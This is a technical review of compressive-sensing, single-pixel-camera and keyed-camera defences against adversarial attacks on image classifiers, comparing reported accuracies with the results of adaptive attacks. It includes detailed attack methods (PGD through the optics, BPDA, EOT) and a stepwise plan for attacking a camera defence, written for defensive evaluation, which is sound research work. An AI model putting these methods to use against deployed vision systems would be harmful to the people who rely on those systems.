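Kravets and colleagues ran computer simulations and an optical experiment. In the experiment, a compressive single-pixel camera captured adversarial images, and the classifier had to recognise the objects in them. The letter's public abstract does not give the dataset, classifier, attack, sampling ratio or any accuracies, with or without the defence, so readers cannot compare the defence with adversarial training from the abstract alone.

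According to the abstract, the images were already adversarial when the camera captured them, so this is a scene-side test. The abstract does not specify whether the group printed or displayed the images, or how they computed the perturbations. If they altered digital pictures pixel by pixel and then showed them to the camera, the result is weak evidence about stickers or projected light, for the reason given in the first section.

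How Kravets and colleagues computed the perturbations matters more. An attacker who ignores the camera optimises δ to make the classifier f give the wrong label for s + δ. An attacker who takes the camera into account optimises δ for f(R(Φ(s + δ))), where R is the recovery program. It is unclear from the abstract which kind of attack they used. They claim that encoding prevents counterattacks, so they may have considered the second kind ruled out.

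The optical experiment would also need a control. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* points out that the processing inside a normal camera can destroy, introduce or amplify adversarial patterns. If a classifier correctly labels an attacked image captured by a single-pixel camera, the cause may be compressive sensing, but it may also be blur, noise or slight misalignment. An experimenter can separate these by photographing the same attacked images with an ordinary camera of the same resolution. The compressive measurement has helped only if the ordinary camera's pictures still fool the classifier. Both cameras also have to capture unaltered images, because blur that removes a perturbation can also ruin the classifier's accuracy.

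Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Compressive Sensing on the Security of Computer Vision Systems* that the group presented the defence as one that can also run in software, on databases of already attacked images. The filtering therefore does not depend on the mirrors, since anyone with an attacked photograph can multiply it by Φ on a computer and run the same recovery program. Any advantage the hardware adds must come from the encoding.

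### What the encoding prevents

An ordinary camera stores a plain picture, and an intruder who can write to that file can run PGD on it. In a single-pixel camera, the plain picture doesn't exist until after step 5. Before then, the computer holds only a list of totals, and an intruder without Φ cannot tell which total depends on which part of the scene. Engineers already use this property for encryption. For example, *Optical Encryption Using Attention-Inserted Physics-Driven Single-Pixel Imaging* (Yu, Wang and Shang) describes a network that encrypts the readings of two images together with a series of keys.

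Encoding protects against an intruder who has access to the readings but not to Φ. It hides the picture, so the intruder cannot work out which small change to the readings would change the result from cat to dog. But it doesn't verify that the readings are genuine, so the intruder can still corrupt them at random. If the camera uses the same patterns every time, they can also replace today's readings with yesterday's, and the recovery program will produce yesterday's scene.

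The protection ends once the recovery program has produced the picture, because an intruder can then alter it like a picture from any other camera. The program also needs the patterns in Φ, so an intruder who gets into the computer running it may well obtain them too.

An attacker who puts a sticker on the object does not alter the readings directly. As the previous section described, keeping Φ secret prevents this attacker from fitting a perturbation to Φ, but does not prevent perturbations made of the same smooth patterns as the picture itself. The rest of the claim depends on how hard it is to discover Φ, which is a separate question.

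### How much a secret reconstruction is worth

A brief literature search found no independent replication of the optical experiment and no adaptive attack on a single-pixel camera used as a defence. The closest study, by Cheng and colleagues, ran entirely in software and used neural networks to reconstruct the images.

Their attacker always has full knowledge of the classifier and tries to make it choose one particular wrong class. The attacker alters the image before the compressive step, as a scene-side attacker would. In one version of the test, the attacker does not know the compressive step and runs PGD on the classifier alone. In the other, the attacker knows the compressive step and runs PGD through it and the classifier together. This does not require BPDA, because the reconstruction is a network and has a gradient.

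On a set of face photographs, the first attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time against one classifier and 8.6% against another, while the second attacker succeeded 99.7% and 100% of the time. Both attackers faced the same defended system, so practically all of its protection came from what the first attacker didn't know.

Cheng and colleagues tested three reconstruction networks, each using about a tenth as many measurements as the image has pixels. ISTA-Net is the most like a single-pixel camera. It multiplies the image by a compressive matrix, and its layers then imitate the successive rounds of a classical recovery algorithm. The table shows how much ISTA-Net changed the attacker's success rate, in percentage points, compared with the same classifier (DenseNet-121) without a compressive step. Negative numbers mean it helped the defender.

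| Images | ε = 0.05, ISTA-Net unknown | ε = 0.05, known | ε = 0.005, ISTA-Net unknown | ε = 0.005, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | −91.8 | 0 | −78.9 | +12.3 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | −93.9 | 0 | −70.9 | +24.9 |
| Chest X-rays | −82.1 | 0 | −90.8 | 0 |

The positive numbers are the most worrying because they mark cases where an attacker did better against the defence than against a classifier with no defence. This happened on faces and on CIFAR-10, with the smaller perturbation and an attacker who knew ISTA-Net. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the networks amplifying the perturbations. All three did so, ISTA-Net by 1.5 to 2 times as much as the other two, and an informed attacker can choose a perturbation that stays effective as it grows. The worked example in the previous section showed a similar effect for a much simpler recovery method.

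The networks also enlarged the uninformed attacker's perturbations, mainly along the outlines of objects, which does not fit well with the idea that compressive sensing filters perturbations out. Those attacks still mostly failed, seemingly because the reconstruction scrambled the perturbations so that they no longer matched the classifier's weaknesses. A defence that works this way depends on the attacker not knowing how it scrambles them.

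The defence can also offer little protection when the attacker doesn't know the reconstruction method. At ε = 0.05, a simpler network called SDA, which shrinks the image by keeping the brightest value in each small block, lowered the uninformed attacker's success rate by only 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on the X-rays. Cheng and colleagues found that more of the original perturbation survived in SDA's output than in the other networks' outputs.

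The uninformed attacker in these tests also ignored the compressive step. A real attacker would probably train a substitute for it or download one. Cheng and colleagues used ISTA-Net's published weights, which are available to attackers too. The figure of 8.7% is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker without inside knowledge could achieve.

It is less certain how far the results carry over to the hardware. The simulated measurements contained no photon noise, lens blur or lamp drift. In *A comparison of deep learning-based compressive imaging methods from a practitioner's perspective*, Stern, Kandalaft and colleagues, including Kravets, criticise most learned methods of compressive imaging because their designers also simulate the sensing and ignore what real optics can do. Real imperfections would make the informed attacker's job harder, though expectation over transformation is designed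 to handle such variation. Kravets and colleagues may also have used a classical recovery program, which could respond differently from a network.

There is also some direct evidence that computing with light gives no protection by itself. Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, mention the single-pixel work but attack a different system, a linear classifier that multiplies images by weights in a mesh of interferometers (devices that split beams of light and recombine them). Their attack raises the score of the second-best class, lowers the score of the right one, and penalises visible changes. It fooled the classifier on 84% of 200 handwritten digits and 88% of 200 pictures of clothing, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, it succeeded on 62% and 50%. The attack uses the classifier's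 weights directly, and an attacker who knows Φ can use Φ in the same way, because a single-pixel camera's readings are also weighted sums.

A compressive camera also adds a component that an attacker can corrupt, the network that reconstructs the image. Cheng and colleagues considered a dishonest supplier who trains this network so that the classifier gives unaltered images of one chosen class a label the supplier has picked. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet classifier, this raised the share of such images given that label by 47 percentage points for CSNet, a purely learned network, but by only 6 for ISTA-Net. On the chest X-rays the increases were 78 and 64 points. A classical recovery program has no learned weights to poison, which is an argument for using one even though it is slow.

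### Three-dimensional images and the "optical firewall"

Kravets, Javidi and Stern soon extended the idea to 3D images in *Defending deep neural networks from adversarial attacks on three-dimensional images*, a conference paper from July 2021. They again claimed that compressive sensing defends the classifier and encrypts the image to avoid counterattacks. The one-sentence abstract gives no results.

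They also published a paper that year on point clouds. A point cloud is a list of positions in space, such as a laser scanner produces by measuring the distance to many points on a car or a pedestrian. An attacker can shift, add or delete points, and a classifier may then mistake the object for something else. According to Cheng and colleagues, the group's work on pictures and point clouds showed that compressive sensing can thwart attacks efficiently.

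Other defences for point clouds have a poor record. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) describes an attack tailored to each of the leading defences of the time, with a 100% success rate. The compressive defence came later, so it was not among them, but this record is a good reason to wait for an adaptive test before relying on any new defence.

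*Optical firewall for defending deep neural networks from adversarial attacks*, the group's November 2021 overview of its work, describes the common element as "optical encrypted acquisition", which emphasises secrecy rather than sparsity. The camera resembles a firewall in that it acts only on what passes through it. The comparison may mislead, though, because a network firewall blocks traffic that breaks its rules, while a compressive camera passes on some version of everything it receives and does not flag suspicious scenes.

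### Time, light and movement

The time to take a picture is the number of patterns divided by the number the modulator can show per second. The figures in the table are for a micromirror device that shows 20,000 patterns a second, a picture of 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, and a recovery program that keeps 2% of the coefficients. The last column shows how much of a random perturbation with norm 1 is left after recovery, calculated with the idealised formula from the previous section.

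| Patterns, as a share of pixels | Number of patterns | Time | Perturbation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (complete set, perpendicular to each other) | 65,536 | 3.3 s | 0.14 |
| 25% | 16,384 | 0.82 s | 0.32 |
| 10% | 6,554 | 0.33 s | 0.51 |

The designer has to trade speed against filtering. Using a tenth as many patterns makes the camera ten times faster but lets through more than three times as much of the perturbation.

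These times are optimistic. The usual theory assumes patterns with both positive and negative entries. Mirrors can reproduce these only by showing each pattern and its opposite, which doubles the time unless a second detector collects the light from the "off" mirrors. Running the recovery program adds more time. The time also rises with the number of pixels. At a 25% share, a picture of 32 × 32 pixels takes 13 milliseconds and one of a million pixels takes 12.5 seconds. A liquid-crystal modulator that shows 60 patterns a second would need four and a half minutes to capture the picture that takes 0.82 seconds in the table.

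The detector also receives little light. Each pattern lasts only 50 microseconds, and half the light misses the detector because half the mirrors are off. The readings are very similar, and all the information about the picture is in their small differences. For an evenly lit scene of n pixels, random patterns give readings that typically differ from their average by a fraction 1/√n, which is 0.4% for 65,536 pixels.

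Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons varies by about √N. To keep this noise down to a tenth of the differences between readings, the detector has to count about 6.6 million photons in each 50-microsecond exposure, or 200 per mirror, counting the mirrors that are off and assuming a perfect detector. The single-pixel camera takes 820 milliseconds to capture a picture, whereas an ordinary sensor in the same light would collect 10,000 photons per pixel, enough for a picture with 1% noise, in 2.5 milliseconds.

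A faint perturbation can survive the photon noise. Changing the brightness of every pixel by 1%, up or down at random, typically alters a reading by 256 photons, while the noise in that reading is 2,560. But across all 16,384 readings, the effects of the perturbation add up and the noise mostly cancels, as it did across the 10,000 pixels of the cat. Taken together, the readings record the perturbation at about 13 times the level of the noise.

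Movement causes more trouble in a single-pixel camera than in an ordinary one. Suppose the picture is 2.56 metres wide, so that one pixel covers a centimetre, and a person walks across it at 1.4 metres per second. During a 0.82-second capture, they move 115 pixels. An ordinary camera would show a smear along their path and leave the rest of the picture intact. In a single-pixel camera, each reading belongs to a slightly different scene, so no single picture fits all of them, and the recovery program spreads the errors over the whole image. To keep the movement below one pixel, the camera would have to finish in 7 milliseconds, which is only enough time for about 140 patterns.

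Changes in the lighting have a similar effect. If a lamp flickers by 1%, the reading changes by more than twice the usual difference between patterns. An attacker who knew the patterns and could vary a lamp in step with them could add any error they liked to the readings without touching the object, an option that ordinary cameras do not offer. To match the 1% perturbation above, they would need to vary the light by only about 0.004%. Secret patterns would prevent this attack. A second detector for the light from the "off" mirrors would also prevent it, because the two detectors together measure the total brightness and the computer can divide it out.

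A single-pixel camera is hard to justify in visible light if it serves only as a filter. An ordinary camera followed by a compressive program applies the same sparsity assumption to a sharper picture, and does it faster. The case is better in the infrared, where silicon sensors do not work. Duarte and colleagues estimated in 2008 that a camera costing $500 for visible light would cost $50,000 for the infrared at a comparable resolution. If a designer has already chosen a single detector to save money, the encoding and whatever filtering the camera provides add little to the cost.

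## The same idea in software, tested by attackers who adapt

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on a single-pixel camera used as a defence, but researchers have attacked several software defences that work on the same principle. Each one samples an image, discards part of it and rebuilds a picture using an assumption about what pictures look like. The three below rely, in order, on pictures being smooth, consisting of a few frequencies, and having rows that resemble one another. The first reported results were good for all three, but each lost most or all of its advantage once an attacker took the reconstruction into account.

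### Dropping pixels and smoothing over the gaps

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) describes one of its defences as a compressed sensing approach. The defence drops each pixel with a probability of 50% and rebuilds the picture from the rest. A single-pixel camera would do the same if it switched on one mirror at a time and skipped a random half of the mirrors.

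The program fills the gaps by minimising total variation, which is roughly the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 has a total variation of 0.05, and a completely flat row has none. An edge that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 costs 0.6 whether it is sharp or gradual. Minimising total variation therefore removes faint speckle and mostly leaves edges alone. The program looks for the picture z that minimises

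‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where x is the image it received, M is 1 for a pixel it kept and 0 for one it dropped, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ (here 0.03) sets how strongly smoothness counts.

Guo and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on pictures rebuilt this way. Their attacker knew the classifier but not the dropping and rebuilding, and used perturbations with an L2 norm of about 6% of the image's own. Accuracy was 66% on unaltered images and between 31% and 48% under four attacks. A network with an early form of adversarial training was 69% accurate against the one-step attack it had trained on, but only 2% to 22% accurate against the other three. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because their attacker did not know part of their defence.

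One warning sign in the results was that a single gradient step cut accuracy to 31%, while the iterative version of the same attack only cut it to 41%. Guo and colleagues nevertheless argued that the defence was strong because it was random and hard to differentiate, and they saw it as a weakness of adversarial training that an attacker can differentiate the trained network.

Athalye and colleagues removed both obstacles. They used BPDA, treating the rebuilding step as if it left the image unchanged when they computed the gradient, and EOT, averaging the gradient over random draws. The accuracy of the strongest defence in the group fell to 0%, and the attack produced its target wrong class every time. The perturbation's norm was 1% of the image's, the smallest size that Guo and colleagues had considered. At that size, the best defences had kept over 60% accuracy against the original attacks.

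The classifier can recognise the rebuilt picture only if it looks much like the original, which is also what this form of BPDA requires.

### Separating specks from frequencies

The second defence deals with attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. As described in the section on compressive sensing, it treats the picture and the specks as two unknowns that are sparse in different bases. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, separate them with a form of iterative hard thresholding:

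1. Start with a blank picture and no specks.
2. Subtract the current specks from the received image, and keep the k largest frequency coefficients of what is left. These are the new picture.
3. Subtract the current picture from the received image, and keep the t largest pixels of what is left. These are the new specks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both settle, then classify the picture.

Bafna and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered coefficients is at most a constant times √(kt/n) times the norm of the part of the image that the k coefficients leave out. This bound is weak for small images. With n = 784 pixels, k = 40 coefficients and t = 15 specks, √(kt/n) is 0.87, so even before multiplying by the constant, the bound allows an error almost as large as the norm of the part left out.

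The first results were still striking. In one experiment, an attack on 30 pixels cut accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the correction restored it to 83.1%. In another, an attack with no limit on the number of pixels it could change fooled the classifier every time, but accuracy after correction was 85.7%. These attacks did not take the correction into account. Bafna and colleagues considered an attacker who might, but thought it unclear how such an attack would work because they believed the defence was non-differentiable.

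Tramèr and colleagues found that the correction was differentiable. Every step is ordinary arithmetic except keeping the largest values, and that step also has a usable gradient. The gradient passes through the kept values unchanged and is zero for the others. They rewrote the correction in a software library that computes gradients automatically and ran an existing L0 attack on the correction and the classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 without any defence.

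They had suspected this from the original figures. The paper claimed more than 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 altered pixels, but research from 2019 found that altering 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

Bafna and colleagues had suggested starting the algorithm from random values if attackers adapted, but did not do this in their experiments. Random starts would probably add little protection. Their guarantee holds from any starting point because the algorithm pulls different starts towards similar answers, and an attacker can average over the remaining variation.

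### Filling in a matrix

*ME-Net* (2019) treats the image as a matrix, a table of numbers, and assumes that it has low rank, meaning that all its rows are mixtures of a few basic rows. Missing entries can then be worked out from the others. For example, if every row is a multiple of one basic row, and the table has the rows (2, 4) and (3, ?), the missing entry must be 6. The defence deletes pixels at random and fills in the table by one of several methods. Nuclear-norm minimisation favours low-rank tables, much as basis pursuit favours sparse solutions. Universal singular value thresholding (USVT) discards the weaker basic patterns. The classifier trains on many reconstructions of each image.

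Its designers claimed better robustness than the best earlier defences under both black-box and white-box attacks. They had done more than most to test it, including attacking it with BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and got similar accuracy, 35% for the basic version and 50% with adversarial training added.

The attack's one flaw was that it used a single random mask for each gradient, so each step partly fitted the perturbation to a mask that the defence would never use again. Restarting the attack from different points does not fix this, because every step is still noisy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15% for the basic version and 32% for the adversarially trained one. The same network design keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net had made it less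 robust. They think this is because the attack used in training was too weak to make the network much more robust.

They also looked into where the remaining 15% came from. On CIFAR-10, the USVT reconstruction method returned roughly the image with the holes still in it. When they removed the masking and reconstruction and attacked the classifier alone, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the surviving robustness therefore seems to come from training on damaged pictures, and any classifier can be trained this way without a filter in front of it.

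| Defence | Accuracy first reported under attack | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel dropping and total variation, ImageNet | 31–48% | 0% (strongest defence in the group, smaller perturbation) |
| Sparse Fourier correction, L0 attacks | 83–86% | Fails at a median of 14.8 pixels; 15 with no defence |
| ME-Net with USVT, CIFAR-10 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with USVT and adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 32% |

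### Why they failed

Like Gupta and colleagues, the designers of the first two defences computed perturbations for the classifier alone, then measured how often the reconstruction stopped them from working. This shows how fragile those perturbations were, but not whether others of the same size would fool the whole system.

Designers usually had a reason for not attacking the whole system, most often that it would be too hard. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers thought that averaging over the random choices was "computationally impossible". The designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, but expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced that to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

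PixelDefend cleans images with a generative model in a long series of steps. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the full system because it is hard to differentiate through all those steps. BPDA skipped that calculation and reduced accuracy to 9%. A compressive camera's recovery program is similarly hard to differentiate through, and an attacker can avoid the calculation in the same way.

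A better gradient isn't always enough to break a defence. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the network's outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, just as sparse recovery preserves a perturbation made of the coefficients it keeps. The real version searches for the closest image imperfectly, which gave it some protection, and their best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

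Adaptive attacks have not reduced every reconstruction defence to zero. Peck and Goossens tested a recovery step with random Fourier measurements, which kept 53.5% on ImageNet under an attack on the whole system, although a transfer test cast some doubt on that figure. Tramèr and colleagues say that the techniques they defeated may have some merit, but that only a strong adaptive attack can show how much.

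### Learned reconstruction can be fooled too

Modern compressive systems often replace the recovery algorithm with a neural network, which has its own weaknesses. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, an attacker who knew the reconstruction network and used a large enough perturbation did as well as if the network were not there. At ε = 0.05, the compressive step changed that attacker's success rate by less than two percentage points for every combination of three reconstruction networks, three classifiers and three datasets.

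At ε = 0.005 the results varied more. The next table compares the ISTA-Net figures from the previous section with those for the other two networks. The figures are changes in the attacker's success rate, in percentage points, with the DenseNet classifier. The first figure is for an attacker who does not know the reconstruction network, and the second is for one who does.

| Images | CSNet | SDA | ISTA-Net |
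|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −80.3 / −44.0 | −61.2 / −57.4 | −78.9 / +12.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | −69.9 / −35.8 | −45.9 / −42.1 | −70.9 / +24.9 |
| Chest X-rays | −87.6 / −0.6 | −16.8 / −1.3 | −90.8 / 0 |

CSNet and SDA protected against faint perturbations on faces and CIFAR-10 even when the attacker knew about the defences, so some of their filtering does work. The filtering made almost no difference on the X-rays.

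The networks also rank in opposite orders against the two attackers. SDA, the simplest network, was the weakest of the three against the uninformed attacker on every dataset and the strongest against the informed one. A designer who tested only with an uninformed attacker would pick CSNet or ISTA-Net and reject the network that protects best against an informed one. SDA probably ranks this way because it alters the perturbation least. It therefore weakens an uninformed attack only slightly, and knowing about the reconstruction gives an attacker little advantage.

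Cheng and colleagues then tried placing a second filter between the reconstruction and the classifier. Without it, the informed attacker succeeded 99.7% of the time on faces. Reducing the number of brightness levels lowered that rate by 63.6 percentage points, random noise by 47.0, a median blur by 39.4 and JPEG compression by 3.1. These attacks took the reconstruction into account but not the extra filter, so the test repeats the mistake made with early software defences, this time with the second filter. Athalye and colleagues had already used BPDA to defeat both reduced brightness levels and JPEG compression.

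A classical recovery program would not necessarily be safer. Cheng and colleagues cite a magnetic resonance imaging study by Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), which found that both learned and classical sparse reconstruction were sensitive to small adversarial changes in the measurements when few measurements were taken. These data-side attacks are meant to damage the image rather than change a label, but the finding agrees with the earlier calculation, in which undersampling made the perturbation larger.

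### From software to a real camera

None of these attacks involved a lens. To conclude that a single-pixel camera would fail in the same way, we have to assume that the attacker can simulate the optics, approximate the reconstruction and average over random patterns, and that the resulting perturbation survives printing and capture.

**Simulating the optics.** An ideal single-pixel camera computes y = Φs, which takes one line of code to simulate. The real camera also has blur, slight misalignment and noise, but its own recovery program assumes that y = Φs is close to the truth. If that model were badly wrong, the camera would not produce recognisable pictures. A defender can't easily claim that the model is good enough to rebuild the scene but too poor to attack it. (The argument doesn't apply to designs that classify the readings directly, because they can work without an explicit model.)

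The simulation does not have to be exact either. In the first section's example, changing all 10,000 pixels of the cat photograph in the right direction raised the score by 4, and a rise of just over 2 was enough to change the label. If errors in the simulation make the attacker change 10% of the pixels in the wrong direction, 9,000 pixels help and 1,000 hurt, so the score still rises by 3.2. The attack fails only when the attacker gets a quarter of the pixels wrong.

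All this assumes the attacker knows Φ. If the patterns are secret, the attacker has to estimate them or attack without them, and the difficulty depends on the camera.

The software cases offer three ways to approximate the reconstruction. An attacker can differentiate the recovery algorithm, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the sparse Fourier correction, or treat it as leaving the image unchanged on the backward pass. The attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the transformation and use the network's gradient, as *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes for total variation and similar filters.

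Sparse recovery is an easy case for the attacker. Once the program has chosen which coefficients to keep, it fits them by least squares, so the recovered picture is a fixed linear function of the scene, x̂ = Bx, where B depends on Φ and the kept coefficients. The gradient with respect to the scene is then Bᵀ∇f(x̂), where ∇f is the classifier's gradient. If a step of the attack changes which coefficients the program keeps, the attacker recalculates B and continues. The attacker can also compute gradients for basis pursuit and learned networks, but with a different calculation.

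The unchanged image approximates the recovered picture less closely when the camera takes few measurements, because the recovered picture then loses detail. If an evaluation tried only this form of BPDA on a camera with a 10% sampling rate, the attack could fail for that reason alone.

An attacker needs to average over random patterns only if the camera draws new ones for each picture. The attacker can then simulate many sets of patterns and average over them, as with ME-Net's masks. The attacker cannot fit a perturbation to the exact patterns the camera will use, because they have not been drawn yet, but new patterns do not stop a perturbation made of the coefficients that the program keeps.

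An attack of 200 steps that averages over 40 draws at each step needs 8,000 recoveries. At one second each, which is about what ME-Net's nuclear-norm method takes, the attack runs for a little over two hours on one processor, short enough for someone who wants to make a single sticker.

Physical attacks on ordinary cameras are well documented, as the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues shows. Bafna and colleagues note that several of the best known, including eyeglasses that fool face recognition and graffiti-like marks on road signs, change only a limited part of the image. These attacks don't show that a perturbation would survive printing and capture by a single-pixel camera, whose long exposures and low light cause additional errors.

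| Assumption | Established elsewhere | Established for a single-pixel camera used as a defence |
|---|---|---|
| The optics can be simulated | Yes, for other linear optics with known weights | In principle, if Φ is known; no published attack has used such a simulation |
| The reconstruction can be approximated | Yes, for total variation, hard thresholding and learned networks | Yes in software, since the recovery program is the same kind of program |
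| Random patterns can be averaged over | Yes, for random pixel masks, resizing and padding | No, though no obvious obstacle |
| The perturbation survives printing and capture | Yes, for ordinary cameras | No |

The first three assumptions are mostly about computation and are likely to hold for a camera with known patterns. The fourth depends on the physical device and needs to be tested by experiment. It also helps the defender least, because a camera's blur and noise can destroy perturbations without any compressive sensing, and a larger perturbation may survive them anyway.

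An attacker could avoid the simulation by testing perturbations on the camera itself, but such query attacks would be slow. In one attack on another defence, Tramèr and colleagues evaluated the network at 20,000 random perturbations for each of 100 steps. A camera that needs 0.82 seconds per picture would take 19 days to capture all two million. An evaluation that relies on query attacks alone will therefore probably make the defence look stronger than it is.

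### What an adaptive evaluation would require

Athalye and colleagues argue that in a credible threat model, the attacker at least knows the network's design and training method and can send queries. For a compressive camera, the attacker should also know the type of modulator, the number of patterns, the rule that generates them and the recovery program. If the designer wants to keep the patterns themselves secret, the evaluation needs two figures, one with Φ unknown to the attacker and one with Φ known, to show how much secrecy contributes. The claim should also specify whether the attacker changes the scene or the data, and give the limit on the perturbation in the scene, before the optics alter it.

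The attack itself could then go as follows.

1. Photograph known scenes with the camera and use them to adjust a simulation for blur, misalignment and noise. Check it against scenes that played no part in the adjustment.
2. Run PGD through the simulation, the recovery program and the classifier together, averaging over patterns, noise and small shifts at each step. Increase the number of steps and draws until the success rate stops rising.
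3. Repeat the attack with other stand-ins for the recovery program, and with perturbations confined to low frequencies or to a patch.
4. Print or display the results, and photograph each one several times with the real camera.

If the attack works in simulation and fails on the camera, the experimenter has to find out why before crediting the defence. The simulation may be inaccurate, or the printer may have failed to reproduce the perturbation. Testing the same print with an ordinary camera would show whether the printer was at fault.

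Measured accuracy also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them leaves 0%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image before averaging over the images. With a camera that picks patterns at random, each attack also needs several captures per image, since a perturbation that works on one exposure may fail on the next.

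ME-Net's remaining robustness suggests that training a classifier on the camera's slightly degraded pictures may make it more robust with no help from the optics. To separate the effect of the training from that of the optics, the experimenter can attack the same trained classifier behind the single-pixel camera, an ordinary camera, and an ordinary camera followed by compressive software. The comparison should also include an adversarially trained network, attacked under the same limit on the perturbation.

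Optical experiments often use too few images for small differences in accuracy to be meaningful. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points with 100 images and ±3 with 1,000. Capturing 1,000 scenes ten times each, at 0.82 seconds per capture, takes 2.3 hours, so the camera is fast enough for the larger sample, although printing the scenes may take longer.

If the designers change the patterns or the recovery program in response to the results, they have to start again from the first step. The old attack was adapted to the previous camera, so its failure against the new one would not show whether an attacker who knows about the change would also fail.

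## Cameras with a secret optical key

Kravets and colleagues claimed that a single-pixel camera's encoding prevents counterattacks, but this can only be true while the camera's patterns stay secret. Other designers have made secrecy the main purpose of the optics, with cameras that encode the light using a pattern, called the key, that outsiders don't know. They usually aim to protect privacy or expose edited images, and a camera can do either well without helping a classifier get the right answer.

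### A network that reads scrambled images

In *Key-Nets*, Byrne, DeCann and Bloom (2020) propose a camera for homes and businesses that never forms a recognisable picture. Its optics scramble the image, and a neural network classifies it without unscrambling it.

A two-pixel camera shows how this is possible. Its key swaps the two pixel values, then doubles the first and triples the second, so the scene (0.2, 0.6) becomes (1.2, 0.6). An ordinary classifier with weights 4 and −5 gives the original scene a score of 4 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.6 = −2.2. A keyed classifier with weights −2.5 and 4/3 gives the scrambled scene a score of −2.5 × 1.2 + 4/3 × 0.6, which is also −2.2.

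A keynet does this in every layer. Write A₀ for the optical key, x for the image, W₁ and W₂ for the weights of two layers, and A₁ and A₂ for further secret keys. Each key then cancels the inverse next to it:

(A₂W₂A₁⁻¹)(A₁W₁A₀⁻¹)(A₀x) = A₂W₂W₁x

Between these layers the network sets negative values to zero. Shuffling the values or multiplying them by positive numbers doesn't interfere with that step, so the designers use keys that do this around it.

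Byrne and colleagues simulated the optics as a 3D-printed bundle of fibres that carries light from each part of the image to a different place. Electronics then rescale the pixels. On simulated captures of CIFAR-10, their larger network was 86.6% accurate with or without the key. The strongest scrambling increased its size from 1.4 million parameters to 100 million. They did not build the camera or test any adversarial examples.

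Because the cancellation is exact, the keynet gives A₀(x + δ) the same label that the original network gives x + δ, so every adversarial example for the original network also fools the keynet. The original network is secret, but an attacker can still try a transfer attack.

The design also makes the scrambled images and the keyed network public. An attacker who can overwrite a scrambled image can therefore run PGD on it using the keyed network's weights, without learning A₀. People are unlikely to notice the change, since the image looks meaningless to them.

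### A mask that changes

A lensless camera has a thin mask in front of the sensor instead of a lens. Each point of the scene casts a shifted copy of the same pattern, called the point spread function (PSF), onto the sensor, and the copies overlap. The scene is unrecognisable in the raw measurement, but a computer can reconstruct it if given the PSF.

If the mask never changes, anyone who learns the camera's point spread function can decode every picture it takes. *Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask* (Bezzam and Vetterli, 2025) uses a liquid-crystal display as the mask so that the camera can change its key. The prototype costs about $100 and has 1,404 controllable mask pixels.

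They assumed that an attacker had obtained 21,250 raw measurements and the original pictures, and had used them to train a network to decode new measurements without the key. The next table gives the quality of the decoded pictures as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better.

| Who decodes the picture | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Attacker, camera with one fixed mask | 17.9 dB |
| Attacker, camera with changing masks | 13.7 dB |
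| Authorised user with the right mask | 18.5 dB |
| The authorised user's program with an entirely wrong mask | 12.3 dB |

The attacker did almost as well as an authorised user when the mask was fixed, but little better than someone using the wrong key when the masks changed.

Bezzam and Vetterli also estimated how hard it would be to guess a mask. Pictures became recognisable when about 60% of the mask pixels were right. They equate this to guessing a 2,527-bit key, compared with 256 bits for the strongest version of AES, the standard digital cipher. However, they calculate as if an 8-bit pixel had eight levels instead of 256, and they don't account for the fact that any 60% of the pixels would do. Correcting both errors still leaves far too many masks to try.

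But a long key only rules out blind guessing. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has a key of about 88 bits, yet people solve it by hand. The lensless camera's picture also improves gradually as an attacker gets more mask pixels right, whereas one wrong bit in an AES key ruins the result. Bezzam and Vetterli acknowledge that attackers may find a more efficient search.

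The changing mask can also show where a picture came from. The camera uses a particular mask for each user and time, and a checker tests whether a measurement fits the mask its owner claims. The checker chose correctly among 15 masks 81.4% of the time from the measurement alone. When it could also compare the measurement with an ordinary photograph of the same scene, it was right up to 99.5% of the time. The lensless measurement could then serve as a certificate for the photograph.

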